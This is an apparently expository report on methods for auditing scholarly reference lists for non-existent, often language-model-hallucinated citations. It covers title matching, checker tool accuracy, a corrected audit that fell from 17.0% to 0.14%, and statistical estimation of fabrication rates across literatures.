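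An identifier can also make a non-existent reference look real. Two of İlter's chimeric references carried the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted. A program that checked only whether the identifier resolved would have accepted both.

### How similar two titles must be

Checkers rely mainly on titles. As Sakai and colleagues explain, authors shorten names and journal titles and often leave out DOIs, but they usually give a title in full. Small differences in spelling and punctuation are common even so, so a program needs a measure of similarity. The usual choice is the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer title gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

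$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = 1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

The AugMix paper is often cited under a wrong title. Its real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The wrong version leaves out "Data Processing" and adds "under data shift" at the end. Counting spaces, that is 16 deletions and 17 insertions. The longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/78, or 0.58. Some programs instead divide by the combined length of the two titles, which gives 0.79. A similarity threshold is therefore of little use unless the auditor knows which formula it applies to.

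Xu and colleagues accept a reference if its title scores above 0.9, so their program flagged AugMix. They describe 0.9 as a difference of one or two words in a long title, but the rule is stricter on short titles, since a title of 35 characters can differ by only three. To support the threshold, they report that only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that language models generated. The 0.4% is useful evidence that the rule rarely rejects real works, but the 50.3% doesn't support the threshold because it is the benchmark's rate of invalid references, which they calculated with the same rule. Their hand checks of the program's labels are better evidence for the threshold.

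İlter counts a similarity of at least 85% as a match and anything from 50% up to 85% as a partial match that needs another look. After a pilot, İlter added safeguards because different papers can have very similar titles. For example, "A survey of reference accuracy in nursing journals" and the same title with "surgery" in place of "nursing" are 90% similar. İlter's program therefore accepts a match only if every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title has a close counterpart in the record. It also allows for missing subtitles. When it can isolate the title, it compares the record with that alone, because the name of a conference elsewhere in the reference could match a volume of proceedings.

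Eight of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were in the middle band of partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. Only the other five were among the 49 references that the first pass had marked as candidate fabrications. An audit that treated the middle band as harmless would have missed most of the fabrications, but checking it required İlter to review 277 partial matches.

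### Searching several indexes

If the identifier does not establish whether the work exists, the program searches by title. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, matched 95.1% of them against Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, leaving more than five million unmatched. A hand check found that real sources went unmatched mostly because their titles were badly parsed or because they were not academic works.

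Searching more indexes leaves fewer references unmatched. Xu and colleagues searched DBLP and Google Scholar, then the general web, and finally had a language model parse the reference again in case the first attempt had garbled it. Sakai and colleagues built a tool that by default searches only stored copies of DBLP, arXiv and the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers. A reviewer can run it without sending a confidential manuscript to an outside service, but with those databases it will flag most references to work in medicine or history.

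Searching more widely also increases the risk of accepting a work that does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* uses Google Scholar as a last resort and accepts a reference if several sources consistently cite a work with the same title. This rule accepts real reports that are missing from every index, but it would probably also accept the supposed article on hardware tampering that Xu and colleagues found only in Google Scholar's citation entries.

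### "Not found" and "not checked"

A search can end with an empty result or with an error, and only the empty result is evidence about the reference. Errors are routine in large audits. Crossref limits programs to one search a second, or three in its "polite" pool, and returns an error code to those that go faster (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*). Priem (2026) announced in *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)* that OpenAlex would return errors to programs without a free key once they had used up a small test allowance. A script without a key that worked in January could therefore have failed on nearly every search in March.

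Suppose that 2% of an auditor's searches fail and the program records each failure as a missing work. The audit will then report that 2% of references don't exist, about 14 times İlter's rate, even if every one of them is real. İlter avoided this by giving each reference one of seven outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The identifier or a title search confirms the work | 8,645 |
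| Metadata error | The work exists, but its DOI or arXiv identifier is faulty | 41 |
| Partial match | The closest title is between 50% and 85% similar | 277 |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to another work, and no search finds the cited title | 12 |
| Not found | Every search worked, and no title reached 50% | 37 |
| Not checked | A search failed, or the entry had too little text | 8 |
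| Grey literature | A web page, dataset, piece of software or similar source | 261 |

İlter ran a second search for the partial matches, mismatches and references not found. DBLP blocked automated requests and arXiv's title search stopped partway through, so 23 references were left as "not checked". None was fabricated. Thirteen were real works, seven were grey literature, and three were real works whose entries were damaged during extraction.

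Li and colleagues also use a middle category, "potential", for references that the available evidence can't settle, such as one that gives an author's nickname or a page range that no index records. Chatbots seem to decide many of these cases anyway. When Li and colleagues gave 271 such references from BibTeX files to GPT-5.5, it labeled 174 of them hallucinated.

### Comparing authors and reviewing by hand

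In the second pass, İlter compared authors, which can expose a reference that attaches invented names to a real title. İlter searched each reference's author list for the surnames of the first three authors in the closest matching record. This found 67 references with a similar or identical title but different authors, only four of which were fabricated. The comparison also missed most of the chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search didn't find the real work, so there was no author list to compare.

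People still have to check the references that a program flags. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530, and 16 research assistants spent about a month reviewing them, each at least twice. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and the remaining 739 (29%) were invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* likewise attributes most of its suspicious references to mismatched details, valid variants and ordinary irregularities.

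Reviewing the references a program flags cannot reveal the fabrications it accepts. Xu and colleagues therefore checked a random sample of 400 accepted references and found none invalid. This suggests that most accepted references are valid, but it is weak evidence about rare fabrications. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with up to about 0.75% of accepted references being invalid. Among 2.2 million references, that would allow for some 16,000 missed cases, over twenty times as many as the team found.

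Reviewers also need a written rule for what counts as fabricated. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of language-technology papers, counts a reference as fabricated if no such paper can be found, or if a similar paper exists but at least two key details, such as the title, authors, venue or pages, match no reliable source. The AugMix reference with the wrong title would not count as fabricated under this rule because only one detail is wrong. A reference with the right title and authors but the wrong venue and pages would count, whereas İlter would call it a real work with errors.

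İlter's own review has weaknesses. An AI assistant drafted the verdicts on the 326 doubtful references, and İlter reviewed them without a second human judge. Only 46 references got an individual search. For the other 280, İlter relied on the cited entry, the record the program had found, and general bibliographic knowledge. Four references remained unresolved.

### How a rate of 17.0% fell to 0.14%

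The first version of this audit, which İlter published in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 survey papers led to no digital object. İlter called this the "phantom rate" and interpreted it as evidence that invented bibliographic details were endemic. A reader then asked how the 17.0% related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures, in which İlter had attributed 737 of the 939 "phantoms" (78.5%) to parsing failures, which are faults of the program rather than of the papers.

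The re-audit of November 2026 covered the same 50 papers but took the references from the authors' LaTeX source files. İlter then matched each of the 5,514 citation strings from the first audit with a reference in those files to see what the program had actually flagged.

Some of the flags came from a greedy DOI pattern. The first program looked for "10.", four to nine digits and a slash, then took every following letter, digit and common punctuation mark until it reached a character the pattern did not allow, such as a space. Text extraction had often removed the space after a DOI. One DOI, 10.1145/3544548.3581340, ran into the word "URL" and a web address. The program looked up the whole string as a single identifier and, when the lookup failed, recorded the DOI as invented. Crossref had recommended almost the same pattern for recognising DOIs in 2015, and had warned in the same post that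 text extraction can leave stray characters on the end.

This error explains only part of the result. Of the 154 citations the program classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached, 33 had lost their endings, and five looked like complete arXiv DOIs. Most of the other flags came from titles that had lost their spaces and from text fragments that were not references.

The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications. İlter nevertheless included them in the per-paper averages with a phantom rate of zero. İlter's per-paper statistics also did not follow from the archived data, and the study period was four and a half months, not the 16 months claimed, which was too short to support the paper's argument about a stable trend.

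None of the 939 flags was a fabrication. They break down as follows:

| What the flagged citation turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A work that the new program verified automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a faulty identifier, grey literature or a reference not checked | 42 |
| A reference that İlter reviewed by hand and did not judge fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no counterpart in the reference list, probably from tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

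The first audit's sensitivity was also zero. It extracted some citations from the paper that contains the other four fabrications, but none of its 5,514 strings corresponds to any of the 13. Scaling its rate down therefore wouldn't correct its error, because the audit didn't only overcount.

The new rate is 13 out of 9,012, or 0.14%. The denominator is the 9,281 references in the source files minus the 261 items of grey literature and the eight references that the program could not check. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 0.25%. If all four unresolved references were fabricated, the rate would rise to 0.19%, and the original figure would still be about 90 times too high.

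Two checks could have caught the mistake before publication. Comparing 20 or 30 of the flagged citations with the printed reference lists would have shown that most pointed to real papers, and counting the citations in each paper would have shown that 16 papers had a count of zero. Both checks take an afternoon, and an audit that reports neither deserves some suspicion.

### Five checkers on 104 references

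Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on three documents known to contain hallucinated citations. They had checked all 104 references by hand and judged 71 sound and 33 problematic. The 33 included references they could not verify, as well as references with wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs or inconsistencies in publication status. The test therefore measured how well the tools find reference errors and non-existent references together.

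| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |

The tools that caught the most problems also flagged about half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problems. It compares only titles, so it would accept a reference with the right title and a wrong DOI. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the problematic ones, so on these documents its flags were no better than chance. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to poor extraction from PDFs, limited databases and incomplete records, and advise checking every flag by hand.

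Hallucinator caught 88% of the problems here, but only 24% of the faulty references that Li and colleagues gave it as BibTeX. They had created each faulty reference by changing one field of a real one, often the venue, year or page numbers, but Hallucinator bases its verdict on the title and authors. A tool's detection rate therefore depends heavily on what the testers count as a fault.

### How many flags are right

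RefChecker found the most problems, and 32 of its 68 flags (47%) were right. That share is so high because nearly a third of the references in the test were problematic. In ordinary papers, non-existent references are far rarer. Badalova and Mayr quote an estimate from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that they made up 0.27% of references in 2025 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. If RefChecker's rates stayed the same, 10,000 such references would give these results:

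| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent | 26 | 1 | 27 |
| Real | 5,057 | 4,916 | 9,973 |
| Total | 5,083 | 4,917 | 10,000 |

Only 26 of the 5,083 flags would be right, or about one in 200. In general, if *p* is the share of references that do not exist, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

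When *p* is this small, the false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Raising RefChecker's sensitivity from 97% to 100% would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 51% to about 0.26%.

The estimate of one in 200 is rough, because the false-positive rate comes from only 71 sound references. If those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be 39% to 62%, and between one flag in 150 and one in 240 would be correct. But Badalova and Mayr chose documents that they knew to contain bad references, and the sound references in such documents may be untidier than usual. A single document supplied 39 of the 71 sound references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so one awkward layout could have produced many of the errors. The calculation also assumes that RefChecker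 catches non-existent references as often as it caught the mix of problems in the test.

The definition of a flag could change the result even more. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), who built RefChecker, count only non-existent works and substantial mismatches in the author list. They ignore differences in venue or year, and they run a web search on any reference they cannot resolve using the databases. With this stricter rule, they usually counted fewer than 1% of the references in conference papers as hallucinated, so the false-positive rate on those papers must also have been below about 1%. If it were 1%, about one flag in five would be correct in the biomedical example. An auditor should therefore check which of a tool's warnings a published test counted as flags.

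A larger test gives results between these two. *CiteAudit* includes 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and other scholarly sources. Its own system caught 444 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 real ones, a false-positive rate of 5.2%. At the biomedical rate of 0.27%, about one in 21 of its flags would be right. The commercial checker GPTZero wrongly flagged 1,358 of the real references, so only about one in 240 of its flags would be right at the same rate.

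Performance on artificial test sets can be a poor guide to performance on real ones. In *CiteAudit*'s generated set, where the researchers made the faulty references by altering clean records, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references. In the set from actual manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references, or 48%.

All these figures also depend on which list the auditor is checking, because fabricated references cluster. Of İlter's 13, 11 were in two papers, one of which had seven fabrications among its 336 references (2.1%). In a list like that, about one RefChecker flag in 26 would be right, even with the false-positive rate from Badalova and Mayr's test. Once an auditor has confirmed one fabrication in a paper, it therefore makes sense to check the rest of its references by hand, including those the tool has passed.

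## Estimating how many non-existent references a literature contains

Nobody can check the reference lists of two million papers by hand, so researchers estimate the rate of non-existent references in a whole literature in one of two ways. They can flag doubtful references with software, judge each one, and count those confirmed not to exist. Or they can use *baseline subtraction*, which treats the rate of unmatched references before language models as ordinary error and counts only the later excess. In biomedicine, the two methods have given rates per reference that differ by a factor of about 65.

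### Confirming individual cases

The largest count of individual cases comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues (2026). They took 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, and kept the 97.1 million references (77%) that had a PMID. Their software compared each reference with the record under its PMID. From the mismatches, pattern rules removed parsing faults, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed what looked like ordinary reference errors. The software then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated if it found the work in none of them.

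This left 4,046 references flagged as fabricated in 2,810 papers, or one in 24,000 references and one in 880 papers. In a masked check of 500 entries by three reviewers, 91% of the program's flags were right (its *precision*), so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. The check did not measure sensitivity, so nobody knows how many fabrications the program missed.

### What rose twelvefold

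Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 by early 2026. It also states that fabricated citations increased 12-fold in two years, but these ratios give only a 10.2-fold increase in the share of papers with at least one.

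The twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That rate rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 13 times as high, and to 56.9 in early 2026, 14 times as high. The share of papers with a fabricated reference was lower, at one in 277, or 36 per 10,000. It also grew more slowly, because the average number of fabrications per affected paper rose from about 1.1 in 2023 to 1.6 in early 2026.

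Accounts of this audit use "fabrication rate" in more than one sense. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. The whole collection had 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but only 11.4 papers per 10,000 contained at least one. Unless nearly every paper was a review, the rates for reviews and other papers must therefore be shares of papers affected.

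### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose the papers in a collection cite 100,000 works a month. Before language models, a program failed to match 200 of those references because of parsing faults and gaps in the indexes. Now it fails to match 500. If ordinary error still accounts for 200, the excess is 300, or 0.30% of all references. An unmatched reference picked at random then has a 60% chance of being one of those 300, but the method does not identify which ones they are.

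In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues applied this method to 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint collections: arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN, which is mainly for social science and law. They left out references without a title (18.2% of the total) and those that a language model judged to be non-academic. They then estimated the excess with a regression:

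$$U_{ijt} = \alpha + \sum_{t}\varepsilon_t\,\mathbb{1}\{T=t\} + \gamma_j + \eta_{ijt}$$

*U* is 1 if reference *i*, to a work in venue *j*, is unmatched in month *t*, and 0 if it is matched. α is a constant, and η is the remaining error. γ allows each venue its own ordinary unmatched rate, so the estimate of ε does not rise merely because authors cite more works from badly indexed journals. ε is the change in the unmatched rate since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Multiplying ε by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of hallucinated ones.

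The table shows the results for August 2025. The last column is the estimated number divided by the rate, which gives roughly how many references the calculation covered.

| Collection | Excess rate | Estimated number | References covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 228,000 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3.0 million |

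SSRN's rate is seven times PubMed Central's, but SSRN contributes less than a tenth as many references. PubMed Central supplies 64% of the monthly total. Zhao and colleagues analysed only a 10% sample of its papers, which contained 19.2 million references over nearly six years, so they must have multiplied the sample's count by about ten to reach 8,140.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025. They projected the final months by fitting an exponential curve to the earlier counts, so "roughly 150,000" better reflects the estimate's precision.

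The method assumes that, without language models, the unmatched rate would have stayed at its 2022 level. If that is wrong, the estimate could be too high or too low. Indexes cover works from 2021 better than works from last month, so the newest papers may have more unmatched references to real works. References to real works also add to the excess if a language model garbles their titles. But authors who import records instead of typing them may now make fewer ordinary errors, in which case the method subtracts too much. It also subtracts any non-existent references that people were already producing before ChatGPT, so it does not estimate the total number.

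To check the estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The *LLM hallucinations in the wild* supplement reports that the predicted share of hallucinations fell within the 95% confidence interval of the students' result in every collection. With 100 references, such an interval can be nearly 20 percentage points wide, so the check would detect only large errors. The excess was also larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that language models caused much of it. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimates very likely to be a lower bound, but garbled titles and slow indexing make that less certain.

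### Why the two biomedical rates differ

Both teams studied PubMed Central, yet Topaz and colleagues' rate is 0.0042% and Zhao and colleagues' is 0.27%. Part of the gap arises because the rates cover different periods. The lower rate is an average over slightly more than three years, about half of which came before the sharp rise that began in mid-2024. The higher rate covers only August 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers. With about 39 eligible references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, which is three times their overall rate but still only about one-twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate.

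The rules for which references were eligible probably explain much of the rest. A non-existent work has no PMID of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit by Topaz and colleagues only if it carried an invented PMID or one that belonged to another work. They describe the excluded 23% as mostly websites, books and grey literature, but any fabricated journal article without a PMID was excluded too. Badalova and Mayr summarise the audit as covering references with a DOI or a PMID, which would have included many more fabrications, but Topaz and colleagues' letter mentions only the PMID.

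Zhao and colleagues required only a title, but in PubMed Central they dropped references to any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, to avoid counting obscure non-English journals. This also removes fabrications with an invented journal name, so it lowers their estimated rate.

The definitions differ as well. Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which resembles the much longer title of a real paper, and treat it as a reference error. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules for comparing titles, it would count as unmatched unless Google Scholar produced a match. If authors who use chatbots produce more of these loose titles than authors did before, the estimate of hallucinated references will include the increase.

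Missed cases alone probably don't explain the gap. If the two teams had measured the same thing and Zhao and colleagues' rate were right, Topaz and colleagues' program would have caught only about 4% of the fabrications. That is possible, but the PMID requirement is a simpler explanation. Running the same program on a sample of journal references without PMIDs would show how much of the gap comes from that requirement.

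### Counts from computer science

Xu and colleagues hand-checked every reference their software flagged in 56,381 papers from eight conferences. They report 739 invalid references in the text, 136 of them garbled references to real works, but 738 and 135 in a table. They also write that 544 papers contain a single invalid reference and 68 contain more, which makes 612 affected papers. The percentages beside those numbers and the breakdown by conference both fit a total of 604, so 544 is probably a mistake for 536. These discrepancies don't noticeably change the rates.

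Overall, 1.07% of papers had an invalid reference, but the yearly rate rose from between 0.76% and 0.98% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Baseline subtraction works on these confirmed cases too. At the earlier average of 0.89%, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference. About 235 did, an excess of about 105. The earlier rate therefore accounts for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. Some of the expected 130 may also be due to language models, because the baseline includes 2023 and 2024, when authors already had chatbots.

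In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. They considered only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, so they would have missed an invented psychology article. The reviewers also stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one hallucinated reference, so the audit gives no rate per reference.

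Their published tables still let us calculate a range. The software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the 295 affected papers contained 822 of those. The number of flagged references that were hallucinated must therefore be between 295 and 822, or 0.04% to 0.11% of all the references in these papers.

This allows the two designs to be compared on the same data. The software flagged 0.44% of references in 2024 and 0.63% in 2025. With 2024 as the baseline, the excess for 2025 is about 840 references, but at most 822 could have been hallucinated in both years together. Some of the excess must therefore have been real works, unless the reviewers, who gave papers the benefit of the doubt, accepted some fabrications. If each affected paper had only one hallucinated reference, about two-thirds of the excess would be real works.

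*Testing Our Foundations* also counts fabricated references only among those eligible for checking. Of 113,588 references in computing education papers, 73,968 matched nothing in the ACM's records, mostly because the ACM had not published the works. The researchers investigated only the 904 of these that seemed to cite a computing education venue. They confirmed three fabricated references at the field's main conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, and the 17 appeared in 2.3% of that year's papers. These counts are reliable minimums, but they exclude most references to work from outside the field.

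A broader definition gives much higher rates. Russinovich and colleagues, who also count real titles with substantially wrong author lists, report that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. Xu and colleagues, who compared only titles, found at least one invalid reference in 1.5% of NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025. The rates differ partly because the first is for 2025 alone, but a title check also misses any fabricated reference that attaches invented authors to a real title.

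### From 65 papers to 110,000

Of these estimates, only Naddaf and Quill's is meant to cover all of scholarship. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from each month and each of five large publishers. Of the 100 that software ranked as most suspicious, the journalists confirmed an invalid reference in 65, cleared 22 and could not decide on 13. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million publications of that year, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference.

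Allowing only for chance, the estimate of 110,000 could be anywhere between about 90,000 and 145,000. Counting the 13 undecided papers would raise it to about 137,000. The main weakness is that nobody checked a few hundred other publications to which the software gave some risk score. If there were 300 and one in ten had an invalid reference, the estimate would be 166,000. The sample also leaves out small publishers, which have fewer resources for checking references. These three gaps all make the estimate too low, so 110,000 is best read as a rough lower figure. It includes invalid references of human origin.

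The estimate can also be used as a rough check on the rates from PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' sample averages 51 references per paper, so a rate of 0.27% means about one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues found 1.44 fabrications per affected paper. If that average holds, nearly 10% of papers would be affected, six times the 1.6% that Naddaf and Quill confirmed. With the same averages, their 1.6% of papers corresponds to about 0.05% of references. The samples cover different fields, and Naddaf and Quill surely missed some cases, but the comparison suggests that the biomedical rate for 2025 is between 0.01% and 0.27%, and that both of those figures are doubtful.

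### Correcting for misses and false alarms

If an auditor knows how often a program errs, it is possible to correct the rate of flags without confirming each one. With *p*, *s* and *f* again standing for the true share of non-existent references, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, the program flags a share *q* made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

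$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For example, the first pass of İlter's re-audit flagged 49 of 9,012 references as candidate fabrications, so *q* is 0.544%. It caught five of the 13 fabrications, so *s* is 38.5%. The other 44 flags were among the 8,999 references not judged fabricated, so *f* is 0.489%. The correction gives 0.055/38.0, or 0.14%, which is the rate İlter reached by hand. These rates must match because *s* and *f* come from the same 9,012 references.

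In practice an auditor would take *f* from another sample, and small errors in it would greatly change the result. The corrected rate would be 0.25% if *f* were 0.45%, but negative if *f* were 0.55%. An auditor who tested the program on 1,000 real references and saw five false alarms could conclude only that *f* is between about 0.2% and 1.2%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%.

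The correction is even less useful when a checker raises many false alarms. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker had a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 51%. With those values, the formula would give an estimate of 2.8% for a journal in which the program flagged 52% of the references. But their small sample is compatible with a false-positive rate as low as 39%, which would raise the estimate to 22%. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, which makes the formula's denominator negative and the result meaningless.

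Confirming every flag by hand avoids most of this problem because it removes false alarms. The formula then reduces to the share of references confirmed as non-existent divided by the sensitivity. İlter's five confirmed cases are 0.055% of the references, and dividing by the 38.5% sensitivity again gives 0.14%.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because misses are rare. Thirteen fabrications are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 64%, which puts the corrected rate between 0.09% and 0.31%. Xu and colleagues' random sample of 400 accepted references is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 4%. It is better to look where misses are likely. İlter's 277 partial matches contained eight fabrications, whereas 277 references drawn at random from the same papers would on average have contained fewer than one.

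### Thin spread or concentration

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a few careless authors produce most of the hallucinated references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Zhao and colleagues reject the "few bad apples" explanation and conclude that hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers. The contrast is weaker on SSRN, where the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points.

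İlter seems to have found the opposite. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, and 46 of the 50 papers had none. But those two papers had 336 and 194 references, so fabrications made up only 2.1% of each list, and Zhao and colleagues would have put both in their lowest band. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a list is bad, and İlter measured how many papers contain the bad references, so fabrications can be concentrated in a few papers and still be a small share of each paper's list.

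Larger audits also show concentration in İlter's sense. If Xu and colleagues' 739 invalid references had been spread across papers at random, about five papers would have had two or more, but 68 did. CIDRAP reports that of the 2,810 affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit, 2,564 had one or two fabrications and 246 had at least three. Random placement would have produced no papers with three. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references that the program could check were invented.

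So most affected papers have only one or two non-existent references, but a paper with one is far more likely than others to have another. Sakai and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Of the papers in which their software flagged one reference, 5% contained a hallucinated reference. The share was 41% for papers with three flags and 100% for papers with nine or more.

### How large a sample to take

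When fabricated references are concentrated in a few papers, a sample of references is less informative than its size suggests. İlter's confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% assumes that the 9,012 references are independent, but they come from only 50 papers. Without the paper that had seven fabrications, the rate would have been 0.07%, half the published figure.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

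$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of references checked per paper, and ρ is the correlation between references in the same paper. İlter's counts per paper give a design effect of about 5, so the 9,012 references provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. An interval that accounts for this clustering would be roughly 0.05% to 0.45%, still far below the 17.0% of the first audit.

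With about 180 references per paper, ρ is 0.022. If İlter had instead checked ten random references from each of 900 papers, the design effect would have been 1.2, and a sample of almost the same size would have been equivalent to about 7,500 independent references. An auditor estimating the share of *references* that do not exist should therefore check a few from each of many papers.

That plan fails if the auditor wants the share of *papers* affected. Most affected papers have one or two bad references, and a check of ten references from a list of 50 will find a single bad one only a fifth of the time. For this purpose the auditor has to check whole lists. If a share π of papers is affected, the number of papers needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is

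$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of papers affected | Papers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.22% (Topaz and colleagues, 2025) | 1,371 |
| 1.6% (Naddaf and Quill, 2025) | 183 |
| 2.59% (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2025) | 115 |

At Naddaf and Quill's rate, 44% of 50-paper samples would contain no affected papers, so finding none in a sample that small is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

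Estimating the share of affected papers requires a much larger sample than finding one case. To estimate the share to within a quarter of its value at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 60 affected papers in the sample. If 1.6% of papers are affected, that means checking about 3,800 complete reference lists, nearly as many publications as *Nature*'s software screened.

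## Telling machine-made errors from human ones

Baseline subtraction attributes part of a rise in unmatched references to language models, but it does not show which references the models wrote. Judging a single reference means relying on its form, the list around it and the date of the paper. Human errors usually affect one detail and leave the work easy to find, whereas machine-fabricated references tend to be wrong in several fields and still look plausible. But the two kinds overlap considerably, and some real references look worse than fabricated ones.

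### How many fields go wrong, and which

The 29 faulty references that Mohta found in one journal issue had 44 errors in total, an average of 1.5 each, so at most seven could have had three or more. Fabricated references usually have more errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test for reference checkers that includes 108 hallucinated references from real papers. Most of these had several defects, but few of the entries that the researchers made by altering real records did.

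Ansari reports that all 100 fabricated citations from one conference had more than one fault, but this follows from the method, because Ansari assigned every citation both a primary and a secondary fault. The most common secondary fault, in 63 cases, was a plausible title that belongs to no real work. That is hardly a separate fault in a reference already classed as a total fabrication.

When a model writes the record of a real paper, its errors also tend to come in groups. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, 71% of the records with a wrong author field also had a wrong title, and 77% had a wrong venue. Only 33% of the records with a wrong title had a wrong author, because many of the title errors were small formatting differences. But about two-thirds of all the faulty records had only one or two wrong fields, and an auditor could easily mistake these for human errors. A single wrong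 field is not evidence that a person typed the reference.

Wrong author names alone don't reveal much either. They were the most common error in Mohta's survey, and *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that language models also get authors wrong more often than venues, titles or years. The kind of author error is more informative. People misspell names or leave them out, while models often name people who had nothing to do with the work. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name papers' authors and found a hallucination rate close to 100% for papers with few citations. A model working from memory is therefore likely to give entirely wrong authors for an obscure real paper.

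The results of an older test seem to conflict with this. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found wrong author names in only 14% of GPT-3.5's references to real works, and wrong volume, issue or page numbers in 34% of those to articles. But they treated a reference as real only if any errors in its title or authors were minor, so they probably counted the worst author errors as fabrications.

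### 828 suspicious references

Denny and colleagues show in *Testing Our Foundations* that few suspicious references turn out to be fabricated. They matched 39,620 of the references in computing education papers from 2021 to early 2026 to records in the ACM's digital library. Their program flagged 1,278 whose listed authors did not match the record. They discarded those it had matched to the wrong work, and two coders sorted the remaining 828 by hand.

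| What the coders found | References |
|---|---|
| A correct reference in the printed paper, but a faulty copy in the ACM's metadata | 229 |
| Authors missing, added, reordered or possibly invented | 225 |
| An acceptable variant of a real reference | 188 |
| A working group or task force report, which authors cite in many forms | 150 |
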